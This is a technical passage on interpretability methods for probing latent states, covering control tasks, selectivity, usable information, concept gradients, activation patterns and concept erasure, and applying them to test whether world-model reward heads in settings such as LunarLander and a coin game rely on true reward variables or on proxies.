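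$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

(Zhang's "selectivity gap" is a different quantity, despite the name.)

Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent, show that probe accuracy alone reveals little. Differences of 0.1 are due to rounding.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
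| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the multilayer ones could have scored similarly on arbitrary tags. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Stronger weight penalties and fewer training sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not raise selectivity consistently, and with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

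The large probes also often tagged singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe separately picked up signs that a word was plural and signs that it was a name, then combined them. In that case, the distinction between singular and plural names would come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Low selectivity doesn't disqualify a probe, however. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer had 92.3% accuracy and a selectivity of $-0.7$, while the corresponding probe without hidden layers had 89.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe can't extract some of ELMo's syntactic information.

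### Adapting the control to latent states

Words recur, but latent vectors hardly ever do. If each vector counted as its own type, no type in the test set would have appeared in training, and no probe could have memorised its label. The types therefore have to come from the environment's true state, which the researcher can divide into cells:

1. Choose a few true-state variables that a probe could use to recognise a situation. In LunarLander these might be horizontal position, height and vertical speed.
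2. Divide each into bins. Ten bins per variable give 1,000 cells, and each cell is a type.
3. Draw a random label for each cell from the distribution of the real labels, and give it to every state in the cell, in training and test episodes alike.
4. Fit a probe with the same architecture and penalty as the real one to these labels, and score it on the test episodes.
5. Repeat with new random labels, perhaps ten times, and average.

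Repetition is particularly important for rare events. If 1% of the labels are positive, only about ten of the 1,000 cells will be positive, and the control score will depend heavily on which ones. Both tasks then need a score suited to rare events, such as average precision.

The size of the cells needs some care. If a fraction $q$ of the test steps falls in cells that also occur in training, the best possible control accuracy is roughly

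$$q+(1-q)\times\text{chance}$$

If the cells are very small, $q$ approaches zero, so every probe scores at chance on the control task and looks selective. Even a linear probe may learn all the labels when there are only a handful of cells. It makes sense to report the ceiling along with the score and to try more than one cell size. Types based on the episode or the generated level will not work, because whole episodes and levels stay on one side of the split, so no type seen in training would appear in the test set.

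The adaptation also has a weakness that the original lacks. Neighbouring cells get unrelated labels, so the control labels change abruptly and randomly as a few smooth quantities vary. A linear probe fits such labels poorly whatever its capacity to memorise, so its selectivity will be misleadingly high. Comparisons among multilayer probes of different widths are more trustworthy than those between a linear probe and a multilayer one.

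Elapsed time can also serve as the type, which helps when time is a possible proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach on language models. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer, which happens more often for states near the beginning. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn how success varies with position but nothing about individual states. All 50 main probes did better than this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The equivalent for LunarLander would be to shuffle the crash labels among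 states at the same time step.

### Why shuffling every label is a weaker control

A simpler control shuffles the labels across all samples. The labels are then unrelated to the latent states or anything else that recurs in the test set, so a probe of any size will score at chance on new episodes. Subtracting chance from every probe's accuracy does not change how the probes rank. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, this control would have made the multilayer probes look slightly better than the linear one and hidden their capacity to memorise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which a reader could easily take to mean this simpler procedure.

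Shuffling labels is still useful for checking the experimental set-up. If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance, test data have probably leaked into training. *Refit the Probe* uses a good version of this test, which shuffles whole label sequences so that each keeps its pattern over time. Over ten shufflings and three model seeds, the average control accuracy on a parity task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

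The error of a probe trained on shuffled targets can also serve as a unit for reporting other errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report each probe's error as a percentage of it. When they cut the visual input of two models from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%, so those probes did worse than the shuffled one. This is expected, because a single frame doesn't show motion.

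### An example in which the more accurate probe is less selective

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes a LunarLander agent for whether the shaping potential rose on the current step, which determines whether the shaping part of the reward is positive before fuel costs. The potential rises on half the steps. The types are the 1,000 cells described above, and 97% of the test steps fall in cells that occur in training, so the ceiling for the control task is $0.97+0.03\times0.5=98.5\%$.

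| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, unseen cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 91.0% | 57.0% | 34.0 | 90.0% |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 93.0% | 86.0% | 7.0 | 84.0% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | 92.5% | 66.0% | 26.5 | 91.0% |

The probe with 256 units is the most accurate and by far the least selective. Its control score shows that it could have memorised which regions of the state space are usually associated with a rising potential, but not that it did so on the real task, where a simpler rule may have been available.

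The last column reports a direct test of that. The researcher sets aside a tenth of the cells, deletes every training step that falls in them, refits the probes on the real labels and scores them only in those cells. The large probe loses nine points, evidently because it had relied on memorised regions, while the other two lose about one. The probe with 8 units is the best choice because it keeps most of the advantage over the linear probe and generalises to new cells.

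### Baselines

Even a high and selective probe score doesn't show that training the world model contributed to the result. To test that, the researcher has to fit the same probe to other inputs.

One baseline is a probe trained on the raw observation. If it scores as well as the probe on the latent state, the encoder has not made the variable any easier to decode, as with the score in Breakout, which is printed on the screen. In the orbital experiment, the raw input gave a correlation of 0.45 and the frozen network 0.91, so the network had made the variable easier to decode. The comparison is fair only if the baseline covers the same history as the latent state. In LunarLander, a baseline probe for the change in potential needs at least two successive observations. Otherwise, the latent state will score higher merely because the model has a memory.

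This baseline also helps explain why a probe fails. Vakalis built an environment in which the relevant variables were linearly decodable from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. Since the image contained these variables, any failure to recover them from the latent state had to come from what the model had learned to keep.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how accurate a probe can be without training the network. Random layers often preserve much of their input. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on part of speech, compared with 97.0% on the second layer of the trained ELMo. Accuracy therefore showed no benefit from training, but selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the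 untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

The most relevant baseline for measuring the effect of reward is a world model trained without it. If an ordinary Dreamer agent and a copy trained without reward encode a coin equally well, then reconstruction was enough to put the coin in the latent state, whether or not the reward head uses it.

The reward-free copy should learn from the ordinary agent's stored experience, because an agent that never learned about reward would act differently and see different states. In LunarLander, the researcher also has to switch off the head that predicts whether the episode continues. A crash ends the episode, so training this head would make the model learn about crashes even without reward. In MuZero, removing the reward loss is not enough, because the value and policy targets also depend on reward.

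Vakalis also compares against two retrained models. One is trained only on reconstruction, and the other is trained with the usual additional prediction target but with shuffled labels, which controls for the effect of adding another loss. A variable counts as part of the latent state only if the probe's $R^2$ exceeds these baselines by a set margin.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind selectivity. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between a representation $s$ and a variable $c$, which is the reduction in uncertainty about $c$ that comes from knowing $s$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

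$$I(c;s)=H(c)-H(c\mid s)\;\ge\;H(c)-H_q(c\mid s)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the variable, $H(c\mid s)$ is the entropy remaining once $s$ is known, and $H_q(c\mid s)$ is the probe's average log loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the probe has "just learned the task". They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since memory is a large part of knowing a language.

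Their argument then turns against probing itself. Processing data cannot add information, so for a world model

$$I(c;s_t)\;\le\;I(c;\,o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})$$

where the right-hand side uses all observations and actions so far. For BERT, the language model they studied, they argue that the two sides are equal, because different sentences practically always give different vectors and nothing is lost. A perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

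The equality doesn't hold for every world model. Dreamer encodes each observation by sampling from a finite set of categories, so two different images can produce the same latent state. Information can therefore be lost, and even a perfect probe could test whether a particular fact survived. The inequality still holds. For example, LunarLander's crash flag is absent from the observations, so a latent state can contain no more information about it than the observations and actions provide.

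Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how hard it is to estimate the information in a representation. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT must contain at least as much information about part of speech as these vectors, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. They attributed this to imperfect probes. They accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

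*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity on different grounds. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, reached 74.48% on a control task for part of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone, since a representation can make word identity easy to extract. Likewise, a latent state that encodes position precisely will make the cells easy to tell apart and raise the control score, so selectivity always depends on both the probe and the representation.

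### Measuring how easy a variable is to extract

Usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define relative to a class of predictors $\mathcal V$, is the most direct reply to Pimentel and colleagues:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid s)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[s](c)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(s\to c)=H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid s)$$

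The first expression is the lowest average log loss a predictor in the class can achieve with access to $s$. The second is the improvement over the best prediction without $s$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this improvement is the ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only suitable linear predictors, it is $R^2$ times the variance of $c$, so a linear probe's score measures usable information.

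Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, as when someone decrypts a picture. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about it but little usable information. In language research, researchers often choose the function class $\mathcal V$ by preference. A reward head makes the choice less arbitrary because its architecture defines which functions can read the latent state.

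Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by how briefly one could communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations. Their online code works in stages. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model. Both parties then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length in bits is

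$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid s_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. Memorising random labels takes many examples and gives a long one, even if the final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with the two-layer probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Code length gave a more sensible order, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, and 515 and 96 on the next layer up. They also found code length more stable than accuracy across probe sizes. For latent states, each block should consist of whole episodes, because near-identical frames in successive blocks would artificially shorten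 the code. The method as they describe it handles categories, so a numerical reward variable would need binning first.

Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to a baseline $B$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, fit one probe to the baseline and the representation together and another to the baseline alone:

$$\text{Perf}\big([B;s]\big)-\text{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf 0]\big)$$

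The vector of zeros stands in for the missing representation. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's score can mislead. Suppose a latent state encodes only the facts about a lander's motion that the current frame doesn't show. On its own it might score below the frame, so subtraction would give a negative result, but the joint probe would count the information it adds. For part-of-speech information in ELMo's two upper layers, subtraction gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits beyond the basic word vectors, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers therefore concerned information that the word vectors already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues accept Pimentel and colleagues' inequality but conclude from it that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information.

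The baseline $B$ can also be a proxy variable. In the coin game, $B$ would be the true label for contact with the wall, and the probe would predict contact with the coin. On the original levels, the wall label predicts the coin label perfectly, so the conditional score is zero whatever the latent state contains. On levels with the coin in the middle, a positive score means the latent state contains information about the coin that the wall label does not.

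## Reading the reward head through its gradients and inputs

Even a conditional probe does not involve the reward head. The head is differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how strongly its output responds to each part of the latent state. A researcher can also retrain the model with a head that receives only some of those parts.

### The gradient of predicted reward

The gradient $\nabla\hat r(s)$ lists the partial derivatives of predicted reward with respect to each entry of the latent state. For a small change $\delta$,

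$$\hat r(s+\delta)\approx\hat r(s)+\nabla\hat r(s)^{\top}\delta$$

If one entry has a derivative of 20, raising it by 0.01 raises the predicted reward by about 0.2. Automatic differentiation, which the agent's training already uses, computes all the derivatives in one pass.

The researcher first has to choose which number to differentiate. Dreamer's reward head outputs a probability for each of a range of reward values, or buckets. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) describes how to recover a single reward by weighting the bucket values by their probabilities, and the relevant gradient is the gradient of this reward. In MuZero, it is the gradient of the predicted reward $r^k$ with respect to the previous latent state $s^{k-1}$, with the action held fixed.

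Gradients are also harder to interpret for DreamerV3's categorical $z$, because the head normally receives a 1 for the sampled category and 0 for the others. A derivative gives the effect of slightly changing these values, which produces an input that never occurs in practice. Switching to another category could have a quite different effect. Gradients traced back into the encoder also pass through the sampling step. Dreamer handles this step with what Oh calls straight-through gradient estimation, which treats the discrete choice as if it were continuous, so those gradients are approximate.

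Gradients are also local. Suppose a head predicts $-100$ whenever the lander's body touches the ground and 0 otherwise, with a steep transition. The gradient is close to zero on both sides of the transition, even though the head depends on contact. A small gradient at a few states is therefore poor evidence that the head ignores a variable, so the sample should include states near the events that change the reward.

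### From the gradient to a named variable

The entries of a latent state have no names, so the gradient has to be combined with information about how the latent state encodes a variable $c$. The chain rule does this:

$$\frac{d\hat r}{dc}=\nabla\hat r(s)^{\top}\frac{ds}{dc}$$

The first factor comes from the head. The second is the change in the latent state when $c$ changes by one unit, and a probe does not determine it. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, prove that infinitely many choices of $ds/dc$ are consistent with the same probe $g$, because one can add any change that leaves the probe's output as it was. They choose the smallest change that moves the probe's output by one unit, which gives

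$$\frac{d\hat r}{dc}=\frac{\nabla g(s)^{\top}\nabla\hat r(s)}{\lVert\nabla g(s)\rVert^2}$$

For a linear probe, $\nabla g$ is the weight vector $\mathbf w$. The formula also works for nonlinear probes, whose gradient varies from state to state.

The squared length in the denominator keeps the units right. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is $0.1x_0+x_1$, but the network stores $x_0$ at a hundredth of its size. The formula correctly gives sensitivities of 0.1 and 1. An older and more widely used measure, the concept activation vector, divides by the length instead of its square and gives 10 and 1, which reverses the order of importance. Bai and colleagues found that the choice between the two measures seldom made much difference in trained networks, where such extreme differences in scale are rare.

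Whether sensitivities are calculated separately or jointly matters more when two variables are correlated. Bai and colleagues consider an output $y=x_0+x_1$ and the variables $c_0=x_0$ and $c_1=x_0+0.1x_1$. The sensitivities of $y$ to $c_0$ and $c_1$ are 1 and about 1.09 when calculated separately, but $-9$ and 10 when calculated jointly, since $y=-9c_0+10c_1$. They prefer the separate calculation because it agreed better with attributes that people had labelled. But testing whether a reward head uses a variable means holding all else fixed, and only the joint calculation holds the other variable fixed. However, the joint sensitivities become large and unstable when the variables are nearly the same.

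The calculation can also fail when the latent state holds redundant information. If the latent state contains two copies of the coin's position, the probe may read one and the reward head the other. Their gradients would then be at right angles, and the sensitivity would be zero even though the head uses the coin's position.

### Why a probe's weights point in the wrong direction

It is tempting to compare the probe's weight vector directly with the head's gradient and treat a small angle between them as a sign that the head uses the variable. The comparison fails because a probe's weights have to cancel out interference as well as pick up the variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for recordings of brain activity, and their simplest example carries over to latent states.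 Suppose that

$$s_1=c+d,\qquad s_2=d$$

where $c$ is contact with the coin and $d$ is an unrelated quantity such as the brightness of the background. The best probe for $c$ subtracts the second entry from the first, so $\mathbf w=(1,-1)$. The second entry gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains no information about the coin. When $c$ rises by one unit, the latent state moves by $(1,0)$, which is the direction that the chain rule requires.

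Haufe and colleagues call this second vector the activation pattern and show how to calculate it from the weights:

$$\mathbf a=\frac{\Sigma_s\,\mathbf w}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf w^{\top}s)}$$

Here $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance matrix of the latent states. In the example, the formula gives $\mathbf a=(1,0)$ for any variances of $c$ and $d$, as long as they are uncorrelated. The next table compares three possible reward heads by their sensitivity to coin contact.

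| Predicted reward | Gradient | Using the weights | Using the pattern | True effect of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1-s_2$ | $(1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $-0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1+s_2$ | $(1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the weights suggest that the head responds to the coin, but it responds only to brightness. In the third row, the weights give zero even though the head responds to the coin.

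The errors can be just as large with realistic numbers of entries. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 measurement channels. Estimated patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, and raw classifier weights at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty. A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a few nonzero weights can extract a variable that affects many channels. Weights and patterns point in the same direction if the latent entries are uncorrelated and equally scaled, which is unlikely in a trained network.

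For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern has the same direction as the vector of covariances between the latent entries and the label, so the researcher can compute that direction without the probe. For a yes-or-no variable, it is the difference between the mean latent state with the event and the mean without it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested how much measured sensitivity to a concept depends on whether it is calculated from patterns or classifier weights. They built a two-dimensional classifier that ignored a concept by design, then rotated the direction of the interfering noise. Sensitivity calculated from patterns stayed at zero, whereas sensitivity calculated from weights varied with the angle of the noise. They also trained three image classifiers on synthetic birds, where a single body part defined each species and all the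 other parts were random, so the networks had to use that part. Patterns gave the maximum sensitivity score for all three networks, while weights gave it for only one.

Pahde and colleagues also checked the direction directly. They passed the same image through the network with and without an artificial mark, and took the difference in activations as the true direction. In every layer they tested, patterns were closer to this direction than weights were. With a simulator, researchers can run the same check on a world model by rendering a level with and without the coin. Weights remain the better choice for detecting whether a variable is present, because they were fitted to do that.

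### Patterns mix in correlated variables

In the table, the coin and the brightness were independent. Coin contact and wall contact are not, and there the pattern has a problem of its own. Let $c_1$ be contact with the coin and $c_2$ contact with the wall, and suppose the latent state encodes them additively along directions $\mathbf a_1$ and $\mathbf a_2$, with unrelated noise. The pattern a researcher would estimate for the coin is

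$$\mathbf a_1+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c_1,c_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(c_1)}\,\mathbf a_2$$

If the two contacts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the coin's estimated pattern includes 90% of the wall's pattern. A reward head with a sensitivity of 1 to the wall and 0 to the coin would then appear to have a sensitivity of 0.9 to the coin. On the original levels, the two labels are identical, so their estimated patterns are too.

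For a linear head, multiplying the gradient by the pattern gives

$$\nabla\hat r^{\top}\mathbf a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat r,\;\mathbf w^{\top}s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf w^{\top}s)}$$

The pattern that corrects for misleading weights is the slope of a regression of predicted reward on the probe's output, which a researcher could get from a scatter plot without calculating any gradients. The correction therefore brings back the ordinary problem of correlation. With a nonlinear head, the gradient differs between states and adds some information, but the pattern is still an average over correlated data.

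Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern will also highlight channels related to other brain processes if these are correlated with the one under study, and that data analysis cannot tell whether the correlation comes from the brain or from the experiment. But a researcher with a simulator can construct levels that cover all four combinations of coin and wall contact, then regress every latent entry on both labels at once. If the encoding is additive, this recovers $\mathbf a_1$ and $\mathbf a_2$ separately, although any variable without a label can still contaminate both.

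The sign of a pattern also needs careful interpretation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the magnitudes of its patterns because class labels, regularisation and correlated sources can all affect the signs. Someone studying a reward head cannot ignore the signs, because they need to know whether contact raises or lowers the predicted reward.

### The Reward Observability Fraction

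Smolyanskiy and Shock analyse the reward gradient without naming any variables. Their Reward Observability Fraction, or ROF, measures how much of the gradient lies along latent directions that affect the model's predicted observations. The calculation for one latent state goes as follows:

1. Linearise the model around the state. The matrix $A$ contains the derivatives of the next latent state with respect to the current one, and $C$ the derivatives of the predicted observation with respect to the latent state. The reward head supplies $\nabla\hat r$.
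2. Work out the effect of a small latent change $x$ on later observations. After $k$ steps, the predicted observation changes by $CA^kx$. Stacking these matrices for $H$ steps gives the observability matrix:

$$\mathcal O_H=\begin{bmatrix}C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{H-1}\end{bmatrix}$$

3. Find the directions with $\mathcal O_Hx=0$, which change none of the $H$ predictions. The directions at right angles to all of them form the observable subspace.
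4. Project the reward gradient onto this subspace with the projection matrix $P$ and compare squared lengths:

$$\text{ROF}=\frac{\lVert P\,\nabla\hat r\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla\hat r\rVert^2}$$

Smolyanskiy and Shock set $H$ to 25, their planner's horizon, and average the fraction over 128 latent states. Each latent state has 272 entries, 256 for $h$ and 16 for $z$. Few directions have an effect of exactly zero, so they also discard directions whose singular value in $\mathcal O_H$ is less than a thousandth of the largest.

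Their theorem describes what the observations reveal about the latent state in terms of Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the observations change as the state changes. In the linearised model with Gaussian noise, the current observation and the next $H-1$ carry Fisher information about every direction in the observable subspace and none about directions orthogonal to it. This holds for any level of process noise, provided every observed quantity has some noise of its own.

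The theorem doesn't quantify how much information there is about a given direction. Observations could still improve an estimate of a reward that depends on unobservable directions, because those directions may be correlated with observable ones. The proof covers only the linearised model, so Smolyanskiy and Shock tested the trained network separately. They moved latent states in directions well inside the unobservable set and rolled the model forward 25 steps. At the median, the predicted observations changed only 1.2% to 1.9% as much as they did for equally large moves in observable directions.

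The fraction is much less reliable than the theorem because it depends on the scale of the latent entries. For example, a latent state might have two entries that never influence each other, where only the first affects the observation and the predicted reward is their sum. The gradient is then $(1,1)$ and ROF is 0.5. If we store the first entry at three times its size and adjust the rest of the network to compensate, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but the gradient becomes $(\tfrac13,1)$ and ROF falls to 0.1.

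Smolyanskiy and Shock therefore recalculated the scores after whitening, which rescales the latent states using their covariance so that the result does not depend on the original units. Across 22 LunarLander runs, raw ROF ranged from 0.20 to 0.37, while whitened ROF ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Most of the gradient outside the observable subspace evidently lay along directions in which the latent states barely vary. Any use of raw gradients carries this risk, since a head can be very sensitive to changes that practically never happen. Raw scores also distorted comparisons between models. Halving the size of $h$ raised raw ROF by 0.098 but whitened ROF by only 0.007.

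In a revision of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock withdraw the claims in its first two versions that ROF predicts how well a planner performs and can select checkpoints without running them. On further training runs, ROF did not predict when planning would collapse.

ROF would also help little with the coin game. The coin and the wall are both visible on screen, so a model that predicts the image well will represent both along observable directions. A reward head that depends on either could score close to 1.

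### Restricting what the head receives

Even an ordinary reward head ignores some directions in the latent state completely. The first layer of Smolyanskiy and Shock's head maps 272 latent entries to 256 units, so changes along at least 16 independent directions don't affect any unit. This holds for changes of any size, whereas a zero gradient only describes the effect of very small ones. A variable encoded only along those directions would be decodable but unused. However, nothing about training particularly favors encoding a variable there, so for most variables the layer's dimensions don't show whether the head uses the variable.

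The $z$-only head, which Smolyanskiy and Shock trained on two graphics cards, excludes far more. Removing $h$ from the head's input raised ROF, averaged over the last fifth of training, from 0.221 to 0.280 on the first card and from 0.196 to 0.284 on the second. They repeated the comparison with whitened latents only for the runs on the second card, where ROF still rose, from 0.836 to 0.881, though by about half as much. Removing $h$ lowered the planner's return on the first card but not on the second.

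Because the reward head receives only $z$, changing $h$ while holding $z$ fixed cannot alter the predicted reward for that step. If $z$ did not encode coin contact, the head could not use it. But the encoder computes $z$ from both the current observation and $h$, so information about the past can still reach the head through $z$. Training can also move information from one vector to the other, because the encoder is trained together with the restricted head. Researchers therefore still have to find out what $z$ encodes.

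*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent state by intended meaning. It starts from a pretrained world model in the style of Dreamer 4, whose encoder compresses each video frame and was not trained on reward. New networks convert the frozen encoder's output into four groups of numbers, one for each combination of controllable or uncontrollable and reward-relevant or reward-irrelevant. A reward predictor receives only the two groups labelled reward-relevant, while a decoder uses all four to reconstruct the encoder's output.

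To test the separation, Jha and colleagues rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds, in two tasks where the background has no effect on reward. The reward-irrelevant groups contained 79% of the resulting change in the representation in one task and 74% in the other. When they divided the original representation into corresponding parts, the figures were 44% and 46%. The separation is partial, since the remaining 21% and 26% of the change still reached the groups that the reward predictor receives. These shares don't measure the effect on predicted reward, which might change little or a lot in response.

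The restriction also applies to only one of the model's two reward predictors. After learning the four groups, Jha and colleagues fine-tune the pretrained dynamics model to predict them, and this model has its own reward head, which can use all four. Their planner scores actions by the rewards predicted along a rollout, so it presumably uses the unrestricted head. Planning improved from a mean normalised score of 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests, and the improvement can't show that the head used for planning relies on the right groups.

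Each group is computed from the whole frame, so any visible feature can enter any group, including those the restricted predictor uses. The training loss encourages the reward-relevant groups to contain whatever helps predict reward, but it does not penalise copies of that information in other groups. Jha and colleagues did not test whether reward-relevant content is confined to the reward-relevant groups.

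"Reward-relevant" here means useful for predicting reward in the training data. Contact with the wall would meet that standard on the coin game's original levels, so a predictor that uses only the reward-relevant groups could depend entirely on the wall.

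## Changing the latent state to see whether the reward head responds

The most direct way to test whether a reward head depends on the coin is to change what the latent state encodes about the coin, rerun the head and see whether its prediction changes. A researcher can erase the variable from the latent state, move the latent state along a probe's direction (steering), or replace part of it with the corresponding part from another situation (interchange). All three methods can give wrong answers, and the errors are easiest to see in a reward head simple enough to work through by hand.

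### A reward head that uses only a proxy

Suppose the latent state has just two entries, $g$ and $e$. The environment's reward is $g$, and $e$ is a proxy for it. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.95. The head outputs $0.95e$, which is the best linear prediction of $g$ from $e$ alone. (In so small a model, training would probably discover $g$. The example stands for larger models, where the proxy may be easier to pick up.)

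A linear probe for $g$ only has to copy the first entry, so it scores an $R^2$ of 1. The head's mean squared error in the training data is

$$\mathbb E\big[(g-0.95e)^2\big]=1-2(0.95)(0.95)+0.95^2=0.0975$$

and since $g$ has a variance of 1, the head's $R^2$ is 0.9025. Anyone who saw these two scores would be tempted to conclude that the head uses $g$ and is slightly imprecise.

Raising $g$ by 1 with $e$ fixed raises the true reward by 1 but doesn't change the predicted reward. Raising $e$ by 1 with $g$ fixed raises the prediction by 0.95 but doesn't change the true reward. The fault also shows up without any editing on test states where $g$ and $e$ are uncorrelated. The mean squared error there is $1+0.9025$, so the head's $R^2$ is about $-0.90$, much worse than always guessing the mean.

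A sound test of use should therefore report that this head uses $e$ and not $g$.

### Erasing a variable

Setting the first entry to zero leaves the head's output unchanged, which is the right result, but it doesn't erase $g$, because a new probe can still predict $g$ from $e$ with an $R^2$ of 0.9025. In a real latent state, where a variable may be spread over hundreds of entries, a researcher needs a procedure that keeps editing the state until no probe of the chosen class can predict the variable.

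Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of use. If a network needs a property for its task, then removing the property should make it worse at the task. They removed properties by iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the network's activations.
2. Project the activations onto the null space of the classifier's weights, which deletes the directions the classifier relied on.
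3. Train a new classifier on what is left and delete its directions too. Stop when a classifier does no better than always choosing the commonest label.
4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure the change in its output.

Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT on outputting the right word at each position, which it did about 94% of the time before any deletion.

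| Erased property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

In the last row, a probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing that information from BERT's final layer did not hurt its performance. The first row provides very little evidence, because erasing dependencies deleted nearly everything in BERT's 768-entry activations, and random deletion did almost as much damage.

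*LEACE* (2023) introduces a much less destructive method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when every latent entry has zero covariance with the variable. For a yes-or-no variable, this means that the average latent state is the same with and without the event. LEACE finds the smallest linear edit, in mean squared distance, that achieves this. With $W$ for the matrix that whitens the latent states (rescales them to be uncorrelated with equal variance), $W^{+}$ for its pseudoinverse, and $P$ for the projection onto the whitened covariances with the variable, the edit is

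$$r(s)=s-W^{+}PW\,(s-\mathbb E[s])$$

For a single numerical variable $c$, this simplifies to

$$r(s)=s-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,c)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat c)}\,\big(\hat c(s)-\bar c\big)$$

where $\hat c(s)$ is the least-squares probe's estimate. LEACE therefore subtracts from each latent entry the part that rises and falls with that estimate.

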